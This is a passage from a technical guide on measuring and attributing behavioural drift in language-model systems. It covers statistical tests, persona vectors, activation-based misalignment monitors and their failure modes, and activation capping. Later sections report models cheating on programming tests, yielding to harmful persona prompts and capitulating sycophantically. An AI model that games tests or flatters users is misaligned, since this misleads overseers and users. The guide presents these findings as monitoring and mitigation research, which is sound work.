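The team then tests whether the 100 slopes average zero, just as it tested the differences. The average slope is 4.0 words per version. If the noise is independent between versions, the standard error of that average is about 1.0, so the average is four standard errors from zero. Chance alone would produce a trend that strong less than once in 10,000 tries.

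Comparing version 5 with version 0 is simpler and almost as good, and gives a difference of 20 words, or 3.3 standard errors. Comparing each version only with the one before it is a mistake.

A significant slope doesn't prove that the change was gradual. If the average had stayed at 200 for three versions and then jumped to 220, the slope would be even steeper, so the team should also check the change from each version to the next.

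The test rules out noise in the outputs, but not random drift between versions. If each real change were equally likely to go up or down, five in a row would all go the same way one time in 16. Testing more versions or rerunning the whole loop from the start would help.

### How many outputs a rare trait needs

Length has a value in every output, but a verbal tic may appear in one output in a thousand. Suppose its rate rises from p₁ to p₂. To detect the change with 80% power at the 5% level, the number of independent outputs needed from each version is about

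n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate and 0.84 sets the power. The table applies this to a 175% rise, the size of the increase that OpenAI found for "goblin".

| Rate before | Rate after | Outputs needed per version |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.5% | about 75 |
| 1% | 2.75% | about 940 |
| 0.1% | 0.275% | about 9,600 |
| 0.01% | 0.0275% | about 96,000 |

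For the rarer rates, this always comes to about 10 occurrences before the change and 26 after it.

A test suite of 300 cases is far too small to detect the rise reliably. With a starting rate of 1%, it would detect the rise only about 35% of the time. With a starting rate of 0.01%, there is a 92% chance that none of the new version's 300 outputs would contain the tic, even after the rise.

A service that gives a million answers a day produces a large enough sample, 96,000 answers, in less than two and a half hours. But production requests change from week to week, and a rise in mentions of goblins could come from users asking about a new fantasy game. An A/B test, or running both versions on the same sample of logged requests, gives a fairer comparison.

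A shift is also easier to detect where the trait is common. OpenAI's goblins, for example, were about 27 times as common under the Nerdy personality as overall. If the overall rate had been 0.01%, about 3,600 Nerdy answers per version would have been enough to detect a 175% rise under that personality, compared with 96,000 answers of all kinds.

### Traits nobody thought to measure

OpenAI counted goblins because a researcher had happened to notice them. A team can also compare every word in the old and new outputs, but it needs a sensible way to rank the differences.

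*Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) looks for the words that distinguish Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches. Ranking words in the abortion debate by the difference in each party's usage filled the lists with common words such as "the" and "to". Ranking by ratio favoured rare words instead. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but for "April" they were 7.4 times. Chance differences top both lists because common words vary a lot in absolute terms and rare words vary a lot in relative terms.

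Their solution is to divide the log of the odds ratio by its standard error. Let y be a word's count in one set of outputs, N the total number of words in that set, a a small number added to the word's count, and A the sum of those additions over the whole vocabulary. Then

odds = (y + a) / (N + A − y − a)

δ = log(odds in new outputs) − log(odds in old outputs)

z = δ / √(1 / (y_new + a) + 1 / (y_old + a))

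Adding the constant a keeps the ratio finite when a word is missing from one set. These invented examples use a = 0.5 and 100,000 words from each version.

| Word | Old count | New count | Difference | δ | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 5,000 | 5,150 | 150 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
| crucially | 40 | 80 | 40 | 0.69 | 3.6 |
| Byzantine | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.95 | 1.3 |

Words ranked by raw difference have "the" first, while those ranked by log-odds ratio have "Byzantine" first. Ranking by z-score puts "crucially" first, and this is the word most likely to be a new habit. Monroe and colleagues improve on this by using a larger prior for words that are common in general text, which pulls the estimates towards no difference unless the data are strong.

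The formula treats every word as an independent draw, but one long answer about Constantinople could contain "Byzantine" 30 times. Counting how many outputs contain a word, instead of its total uses, avoids most of this problem.

Testing every word also produces many false alarms. With 10,000 words and the usual 5% level, about 500 would pass by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the cutoff for z from 1.96 to about 4.6. "Crucially" would no longer pass, and detecting the 175% rise would take about 3.7 times as many outputs, or 3,500 per version with a starting rate of 1%. A milder correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words to 5%, which is usually good enough for a list that people will check.

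The best check is a second test on fresh data. Kaplan first tested seven traits and found the clearest shifts in two, one of which seemed to have moved by about 18 points. He then wrote new questions for both, and the 18-point shift came out at 12. The winner's curse probably accounts for some of the difference. The overall score across the seven traits hadn't moved at all, which is a good reason not to rely on an average of many traits.

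Word counts can't detect changes such as giving more examples or sounding less sure. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) uses language models to look for such differences. GPT-4o reads a few pairs of answers to the same prompts and proposes scales on which they differ, such as "formal" against "friendly". Two other models then judge a separate set of pairs, deciding which answer is higher on each scale. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and a verdict that changes with the order counts as a tie. The program drops scales on which the judges hardly agree, then uses the pairs whose answers it still can't tell apart to generate new ones.

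A team could run this method on the old and new versions of its system. The method scores each scale by averaging verdicts of 1, 0 and −1, and drops scales that score below 0.05. That cutoff is too lenient for a small team. With 100 pairs and no ties, a scale would reach it in one direction or the other about 60% of the time even if the two versions were identical, so the team should test the remaining scales as it would any other trait.

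The method also misses some differences. When Dunlap and colleagues used it to compare human answers with ChatGPT's, it found most of the differences that human annotators had listed, but not that ChatGPT may invent facts or that people stray from the question. They suspect that the model proposing the differences has the same weaknesses.

### Testing whether anything changed

A *two-sample test* checks whether two sets of outputs could have come from the same source, and it doesn't require choosing a trait first. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed one in *Model Equality Testing* for customers who suspect that a provider has altered a model. The reference can be an earlier sample from the same service, so the test works with an anchor set.

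It measures how similar two outputs are by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. It compares only outputs for the same prompt and calculates

distance = (average similarity within old) + (average similarity within new) − 2 × (average similarity between old and new)

If two old outputs match in 12 positions on average, two new ones in 14, and an old and a new one in 11, the distance is 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4. To test whether chance could explain a distance this large, the program repeatedly splits all the outputs at random into two groups and recalculates the distance. If only 8 of 1,000 random splits give a distance of 4 or more, the p-value is about 0.01.

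With 25 prompts and 10 outputs for each, the test typically had 77.4% power to detect altered models, such as those run at lower numerical precision. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. It also detected a model fine-tuned on code when the test prompts were passages from Wikipedia.

Later results were less encouraging. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that for a smaller model at reduced precision, the power stayed below 20% and was usually close to the 5% false-alarm rate. It also found large distances between copies of the same model, which it attributes to differences in serving software. *DiFR* (2025) describes another test, by Zhu and colleagues, that ranks each output against about 100 outputs from a reference copy of the model. This test requires the reference copy's token probabilities, so it suits teams that can run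 the model themselves.

A distance has no direction, so it can't show whether answers became longer or shorter, or whether users would care. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between distance and change in accuracy on programming problems (R² = 0.39), partly because two models can be wrong in different ways. Comparing answers position by position can also exaggerate a trivial change, since one extra word at the start shifts everything after it.

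A team that has just edited its prompt already knows that the outputs will differ, so the test is more useful when nothing is supposed to have changed. A positive result is then a reason to start measuring particular traits.

### Watching a trait every week

A team that tests an unchanged system every week at the 5% level will get a false alarm about once every 20 weeks. The chance of at least one in a year is 93% if the tests are independent. The false-alarm rate also rises if the team retests a growing sample after each new batch of outputs and stops at the first significant result. Five such tests raise the rate from 5% to about 14%.

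The *CUSUM chart* (short for "cumulative sum"), which comes from factory quality control, is meant for repeated looks. Each week the team measures the trait on the anchor set and calculates x, the distance from the baseline in standard errors. It then updates a running total S:

S = max(0, previous S + x − k)

The allowance k, often 0.5, makes the total S fall back towards zero in ordinary weeks. The team investigates when S passes a limit h, often 4 or 5. S detects increases, and a second total with the sign of x reversed detects decreases.

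| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.3 | −0.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

No single week reaches 1.96, but with h = 4 the chart signals in week 9. With these settings, an unchanged system would trigger a false alarm for an increase about once every six years, and a lasting shift of one standard error would take about eight weeks to detect.

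These figures assume that the team knows the baseline exactly. If it ran the first version only once, and that run happened to produce short answers, the answers in every later week will look slightly long and the chart will add the same error to its total each week. With a single baseline run, there is about a 31% chance that this error is larger than the allowance, in which case the alarm will soon go off even if the system hasn't changed. Averaging 20 runs of the first version cuts the chance to about 1%.

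### When the judge changes too

A program can count words the same way for years, but traits such as warmth or flattery need a judge. Judges' scoring changes as providers update models, teams rewrite rubrics, and people's standards shift while they grade.

Suppose a judge scored the March outputs 7.2 for warmth in March and the September outputs 7.8 in September. When the team regrades both sets together, the March outputs score 7.7 and the September outputs still score 7.8. Only 0.1 of the apparent 0.6-point rise came from the outputs, and the other 0.5 came from a change in the judge's scoring.

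The team should keep the raw outputs as well as the scores, so that the same judge can grade old and new outputs in one session. The outputs should be in random order, with the version labels hidden. If the judge is an LLM, its model version, prompt and settings should stay fixed. An open model that the team stores itself is safest, because a provider may retire a hosted one. Before replacing the judge, the team can have the old and new judges grade the same outputs to see how far their scores differ.

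A judge that consistently prefers longer answers gives the new outputs extra marks if they are longer, and those marks then look like an improvement. Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a before-and-after comparison as long as they stay the same, unless the change lies entirely in the judge's blind spots, but the preference for length doesn't cancel here. The judge that selects outputs inside the loop is also a poor choice for measuring the shift, because the loop has been selecting for whatever that judge overrates.

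A human-graded sample of outputs from both versions helps to catch this, because the team can check whether people see the same change as the judge. Kaplan's classifier agreed with reviewers on 96% of replies that took a clear position, but the human reviewer labelled only 20 of the 60 replies in that check, while an AI assistant labelled all 60. More human grading is probably worthwhile for a trait that matters, but not if the only aim is to reduce noise. In Kaplan's tests, the classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the variability, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the judge.

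### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Even a large, real shift is easy to misread. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions. Accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, some news outlets ran headlines asking whether ChatGPT was getting dumber.

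But all 500 numbers were prime, as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, so a model would have scored 100% by always answering "prime" and zero by never doing so. They then tested both versions on 500 composite numbers. The March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. In their view, the model's default guess had flipped and neither version could really do the task.

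Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, and accuracy on all 1,000 numbers fell from 84.0% for the March version to 51.1% for the later one. If the results for the primes stayed the same, the March version must have been right about roughly 70% of these composites, so it wasn't simply guessing "prime". Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with a factor below 30, which may explain why their results differed, since the March version could have recognised composites with small factors.

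The flipped guess therefore explains most of the original collapse, but the June version also did worse on a balanced test. That doesn't prove it had lost an ability, because it had also stopped writing out its reasoning when asked to, and its average answer had shrunk from 821 characters to 4. To show a lost ability, someone would have to try other prompts and fail to get the reasoning back.

On the programming test, the share of GPT-4's solutions that ran and passed fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version passed 70%, compared with 52% for the earlier version. The code itself had improved, but the formatting would still have broken a program that expected only code.

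GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its answers to an opinion survey between March and June. Repeat runs of the same version, which served as a version of the null test, changed 2.8% of answers for March and 7.0% for June. Run-to-run variation therefore doesn't explain most of the change between March and June, whether or not that change counts as a decline.

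## Finding which part of the loop carries the shift

GPT-4 changed its answers about prime numbers while the questions stayed the same, so the change came from the model or the service around it. Most teams have changed more than one thing since their first version. They may have edited the prompt, let an agent fill its memory and moved to a newer model. Each change needs a different repair, so the team has to find out which one carries the shift.

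### Eight combinations

The team can rebuild the first version and swap in the current parts. The prompt, the memory and the model each have an old and a new version, which gives eight combinations to run on the anchor set. The team should use copies of the memory and switch off writing to it, or the tests will change the memory they are measuring.

These invented rates are for answers that open by flattering the user.

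| Prompt | Memory | Model | Answers with flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Empty | Earlier | 2% |
| New | Empty | Earlier | 12% |
| Old | Full | Earlier | 3% |
| Old | Empty | Later | 6% |
| New | Full | Earlier | 13% |
| New | Empty | Later | 30% |
| Old | Full | Later | 7% |
| New | Full | Later | 31% |

The whole shift is 29 points. In the old system, the new prompt alone adds 10 points, the later model adds 4 and the full memory adds 1. These separate effects explain only 15 points. The other 14 are a joint effect, which appears only when the new prompt and the later model are used together:

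30 − 12 − 6 + 2 = 14

The same calculation gives zero for the other two pairs, and nothing is left over for all three parts together.

Because of the joint effect, two engineers could both have good data and still blame different parts of the loop. Restoring the old prompt in the current system removes 24 points, and restoring the earlier model removes 18. These add up to more than the whole shift because each figure includes the 14 points from the joint effect.

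The prompt and the model can have a joint effect in percentage points even if neither changes how the other works. In the old system, the new prompt alone multiplies the odds of flattery by about 6.7, and the later model alone by about 3.1. Together they multiply the odds by 21, the product of the two. The team can use percentage points to see what users will notice, and odds to judge whether one part changes how another works.

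Joint effects also take more data to measure, because each estimate combines the noise in four rates. The standard error of the 14-point estimate is about 6 points with 100 independent answers per combination and about 3 points with 400.

Restoring one part of the current system at a time saves effort but can fail to identify what carries the shift. Suppose an agent has copied an instruction to be warm from its prompt into its notes. Removing the instruction from only one of them changes little because the other still contains it, so the rate falls only when both are cleared.

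Adding one new part at a time to the old system can also fail to find the cause, because two parts may have little effect separately but produce the shift together. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, found an example in OLMo 2 7B. They compared the model before and after *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to favour the one marked as better. Both versions nearly always refused plain harmful requests. When the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words", the earlier version still refused, but the later one complied about 7% of the time.

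The choice of test requests matters for the same reason. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that narrow fine-tuning changed models' internal activity roughly three to five times more on prompts about the fine-tuning subject than on neutral ones. The anchor set should therefore include some requests that resemble the model's training data or involve topics in the agent's notes.

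If the prompt matters, the team can search it by removing lines, as xAI and Anthropic did. If one line out of 64 is responsible, halving the candidates with each test finds it in six tests. Halving can fail if the shift needs two lines together, or if either of two lines is enough to cause it.

### The removal test

Swapping parts shows where a shift is now, but not what put it there. A flattering line in a prompt could have come from a judge that rewards flattery or from the model that rewrites the prompt. To test a suspected cause, and to see whether the shift outlasts it, the team can do the following:

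1. Save the current prompt, memory and model.
2. Start several copies of the loop from that point. Remove the suspected cause from half of them and leave the rest alone.
3. Run all the copies for the same number of rounds, measuring the trait on the anchor set after each one.
4. If the shift persists in the repaired copies, swap their parts to find the carrier.

The team needs the untouched copies because a shift can level off or fade without any repair. Suppose the team suspects its judge and changes it so that flattery no longer affects its scores. Ten rounds later, the repaired copies flatter users in 29% of answers and the untouched ones in 38%. The judge was driving the growth, but 27 points of the original 29-point increase remain, so the shift is entrenched over ten rounds.

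The team then restores the old prompt in a repaired copy, and the rate falls to 7%. Also clearing the memory lowers it to 6%. That is still 4 points above the original rate, and because the old prompt is back and the memory is gone, the difference must come from the model's weights. OpenAI used similar reasoning when it tracked goblin mentions without the Nerdy prompt.

A shift that disappears when the prompt is replaced usually came from the prompt, and one that stays is usually in the memory or the weights. But in the table, 14 of the 24 points that the new prompt removes also depended on the later model. That model still has whatever made it respond so strongly to the old prompt, so another playful prompt might bring the flattery back.

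### What a team can test through an API

A team that uses a provider's API can freely swap its prompt and stored context, but it can swap the model only for versions the provider still offers.

If the provider has retired the earlier model, the team can run only the four combinations that use the later one. It can still find that the new prompt adds 24 points with the later model, but not that it added only 10 with the earlier one. Stored outputs from the first version supply just one of the missing rates, the 2%, so the other combinations are worth running before a model is retired.

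The team can also try the new prompt on another company's model. If flattery rises there too, the prompt's text is probably enough to cause some of it. If it doesn't, the text could still be contributing to the rise in the original model, because models respond differently to the same instruction.

Finished products are harder to test because the company adds its own instructions. But OpenAI published a command that removes the lines about goblins from GPT-5.5's instructions when starting Codex, so users can compare the model with and without those lines.

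None of these tests can show which part of the training caused a change in the weights. Showing that requires the training data, the model's internal activity, or both.

### Persona vectors

As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Runjin Chen and four colleagues proposed in 2025 that a character trait corresponds to a direction in these activations, which they called a *persona vector*. They studied traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to compute one:

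1. Write instructions that call for the trait, and others that call for its opposite.
2. Have the model answer the same questions under both. Their set-up had 20 questions and five phrasings of each instruction.
3. Use an LLM judge to discard answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour.
4. At one layer, average the activations over the words of the remaining answers, separately for the two groups.
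5. Subtract one average from the other.

In symbols, v = h̄₊ − h̄₋, where h̄₊ is the average with the trait and h̄₋ the average without it. To track the trait, the team takes the model's average activations h on neutral requests and calculates their *projection* on v, meaning how far they extend in that direction:

s = (h · v) / ‖v‖

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Let v be (3, 4), which has length 5. If the first version's average activations are (10, 2), the projection is (30 + 8) / 5 = 7.6. A later version at (11, 5) has a projection of 10.6, so it has moved 3 units towards the trait. Another version at (14, −1) has moved further overall, but its projection is still 7.6 because it moved at right angles to v.

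The same calculation can flag training data in advance. The team feeds each training answer to the current model, averages the activations over the answer and projects the average onto v. Subtracting the projection of the model's own answer to the same request removes much of the topic's effect. Answers with high scores are most likely to push the model towards the trait. Xiao and Aranguri report that Chen's group found strong correlations between the projections of training data and later changes in behaviour.

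### How well monitoring works

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of monitoring independently in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They fine-tuned four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and measured their activations on 115 neutral prompts every ten training steps. They counted a saved version of a model as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers to a separate set of questions were misaligned.

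Their monitor combined seven directions: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, willingness to accept correction, sycophancy and confidence. They compared it with simpler monitors on 468 saved versions, 217 of them dangerous. These versions came from fine-tuning on three datasets that no monitor had been fitted to.

| What the monitor used | Dangerous versions missed | Safe versions flagged |
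|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Size of the change, in any direction | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector caught almost every dangerous version, but it also raised many false alarms. These would be a bigger problem in ordinary use, where most versions are safe. If one version in 100 were dangerous, about 4% of the persona vector's alarms would be correct, compared with about a third for the seven directions.

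The seven-direction monitor gave little advance warning. In four of 24 dangerous runs, it raised the alarm before the behaviour crossed the threshold. It did so at the same measurement in 16 runs and afterwards in four. Its main benefit is that it takes less compute than generating and grading answers at every step.

Training on harmless data also shifts a model's activations. Nghiem and colleagues trained separate copies of each model on good and bad answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the good answers shifted the activations 72% as far as the bad ones, although none of the models trained on good answers became dangerous. A team that sees a large shift should therefore compare it with the shift caused by harmless data on the same subject. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) uses such a pair of models to cancel out the effect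 of the subject.

Projections also can't replace the swap test. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compared how the activations of Llama-3.1-8B changed after fine-tuning and how they changed when eight ordinary turns of dialogue came before the question. The two changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of 0.64 at one layer and 0.72 at another (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation). The paper warns against reading much into the cosine alone, but adding either change directly to the original model's activations also made it give in to misleading cues much more often. If context and training can have such similar effects inside a model, a team can't tell from a high projection whether to clear the memory or retrain.

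### When a direction fails

Sometimes a direction can't be extracted from a model directly. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried 53 traits on two models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write the "evil" examples, so there was nothing to average. A vector from a fine-tuned copy of the model worked instead, so the standard recipe may fail on the traits that safety training suppresses most strongly.

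A direction in a model's activations may predict a behaviour without helping to cause it. In *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that separates cases where a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects from cases where it keeps it. They tested eight models and found no usable direction in those below 7 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing the direction cut these reversals by 4.8 points, or about a quarter. In Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction only just passed their validation test, removing it had no detectable effect.

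Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from OLMo-3-7B after just 0.22% of its pretraining, and these still steered the finished chat model. The vectors' direction changed substantially during pretraining, though, and the cosine similarity between the earliest and last vectors was only about 0.3.

Monitors built on directions are more fragile. When Nghiem and colleagues applied their monitor to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model without recalibration, the version that had worked best on the smaller models missed every dangerous case. Recalibration cut the misses to 16.4%. A monitor calibrated on a healthy model also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, and recalibration didn't fix this. A loop that trains each model on the previous one's outputs could start from a model that is already misaligned.

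Some evidence comes from larger models. *VERS* (2026) took a direction that controls reasoning style from a model with 1.7 billion parameters and mapped it into models with up to 235 billion. The mapped direction shortened their outputs by 30–35%, close to its effect in the small model, but each model needed its own fitted map and tuned strength.

All these methods need someone to name the trait first. To avoid this, Xiao and Aranguri compared changes in OLMo's answers to ordinary user prompts with the differences between good and bad answers in its training data, then grouped the ones that matched. The groups included bolder formatting, longer replies to greetings and compliance with harmful requests. A person still had to decide which groups mattered.

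### The Assistant Axis

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, studied how far a chat model strays from its default assistant character. They had three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. For each role, they combined five system prompts with 240 questions to get 1,200 answers. The axis is the model's average activation in its default character minus its average across the roles, so a high projection onto it means the model is close to its default.

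They then simulated conversations of up to 15 turns, with other language models playing the users. In coding and writing conversations, all three models stayed close to their default. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they moved steadily away from it.

The user's latest message predicted most of the variation in the model's position (R² between 0.53 and 0.77) but little of the change from the model's previous reply (R² of 0.10). The drift in these conversations may therefore come mostly from users' messages becoming more emotional or more probing, rather than from the conversations slowly weakening the assistant character. Drift caused by changing messages would not count as a directional shift under the definition used here, which requires the same inputs.

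A feedback loop could still contribute, because the model's replies influence what the user writes next. To help separate the two explanations, researchers could send the user's tenth message in a new conversation and compare the projection with the original. If the new projection were just as low, the message would be enough to explain the drift. If it were much closer to the default, the earlier conversation would account for some of the drift.

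A model is more likely to give harmful answers when its role is far from the default assistant, but the correlation is moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The kind of role also matters. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers.

To hold the models in place, Lu and colleagues used *activation capping*. If v is the axis, scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest projection allowed, the program changes the activations h at several layers like this:

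h ← h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If τ is 10, a projection of 7 rises to 10 and a projection of 12 stays at 12. τ is set near the average for the default assistant, so the cap also slightly changes many ordinary replies.

In Qwen and Llama, the best cap settings cut harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four tests of general ability. That figure comes from 1,100 prompts that use a harmful persona to try to make a model misbehave, not from the drifting conversations. Without the cap, such prompts succeeded 65% to 89% of the time across the three models, so a 60% cut would still leave 26% to 35%. The evidence that capping helps in long conversations is a handful of replayed examples. In one, Qwen had encouraged a user's delusions about AI consciousness, and the capped version responded more cautiously.

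None of the three models had reasoning switched on, and none was a frontier model. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (Meek, Cox and colleagues, 2026) has since applied capping to a newer reasoning model, Qwen3.5-27B. The capped direction separates passages where the model decides to cheat on programming tests from passages where it declines to. The paper reports that capping significantly reduced cheating with little loss of ability.

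Capping still needs careful tuning. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) studied a related method that adds a direction to the activations. With a 1% limit on loss of ability, only 37.5% of the chosen settings kept their effect and stayed within the limit. Raising the limit to 3% increased this to 72.7%.

### Treating the symptom or removing the cause

Adding an instruction, as OpenAI did against goblins in Codex, is the quickest fix and sometimes the only one available. Meek and colleagues found that written principles against cheating worked well, but they expect such instructions to weaken over long tasks as agents summarise their context or receive conflicting orders.

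An instruction leaves the habit in the weights, so it works only in prompts that include it. The same model may show the habit again in another product, or after someone deletes the instruction because nobody remembers what it was for. Capping has the same weakness, since the habit can return when the cap is off.

Removing the cause takes longer and can still be incomplete. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all 378,341 of OLMo's preference pairs by how closely each matched the shift towards harmful compliance, which cost about $30 in computing. They then changed the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs, about 8% of the data, and retrained the model from its earlier version. Deleting those pairs reduced harmful responses by 63%, to 2.9%. Swapping which answer counted as better reduced them by 78%, to 1.7%.

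The retraining is strong evidence that those pairs caused much of the shift. The pairs arose because GPT-4o, which graded answers from a pool of 20 models, sometimes rated a harmful answer above a refusal. Deleting the bad pairs repairs this model but doesn't change the grading, so the next dataset could contain the same mistakes.

Removing a cause also doesn't fix models that have already learned the habit, or remove copies of their outputs from prompts, notes and other datasets. A team will therefore often want both an instruction for the current model and cleaner training for the next one. It should then test the new model without the instruction, which could hide the habit if the training failed to remove it.
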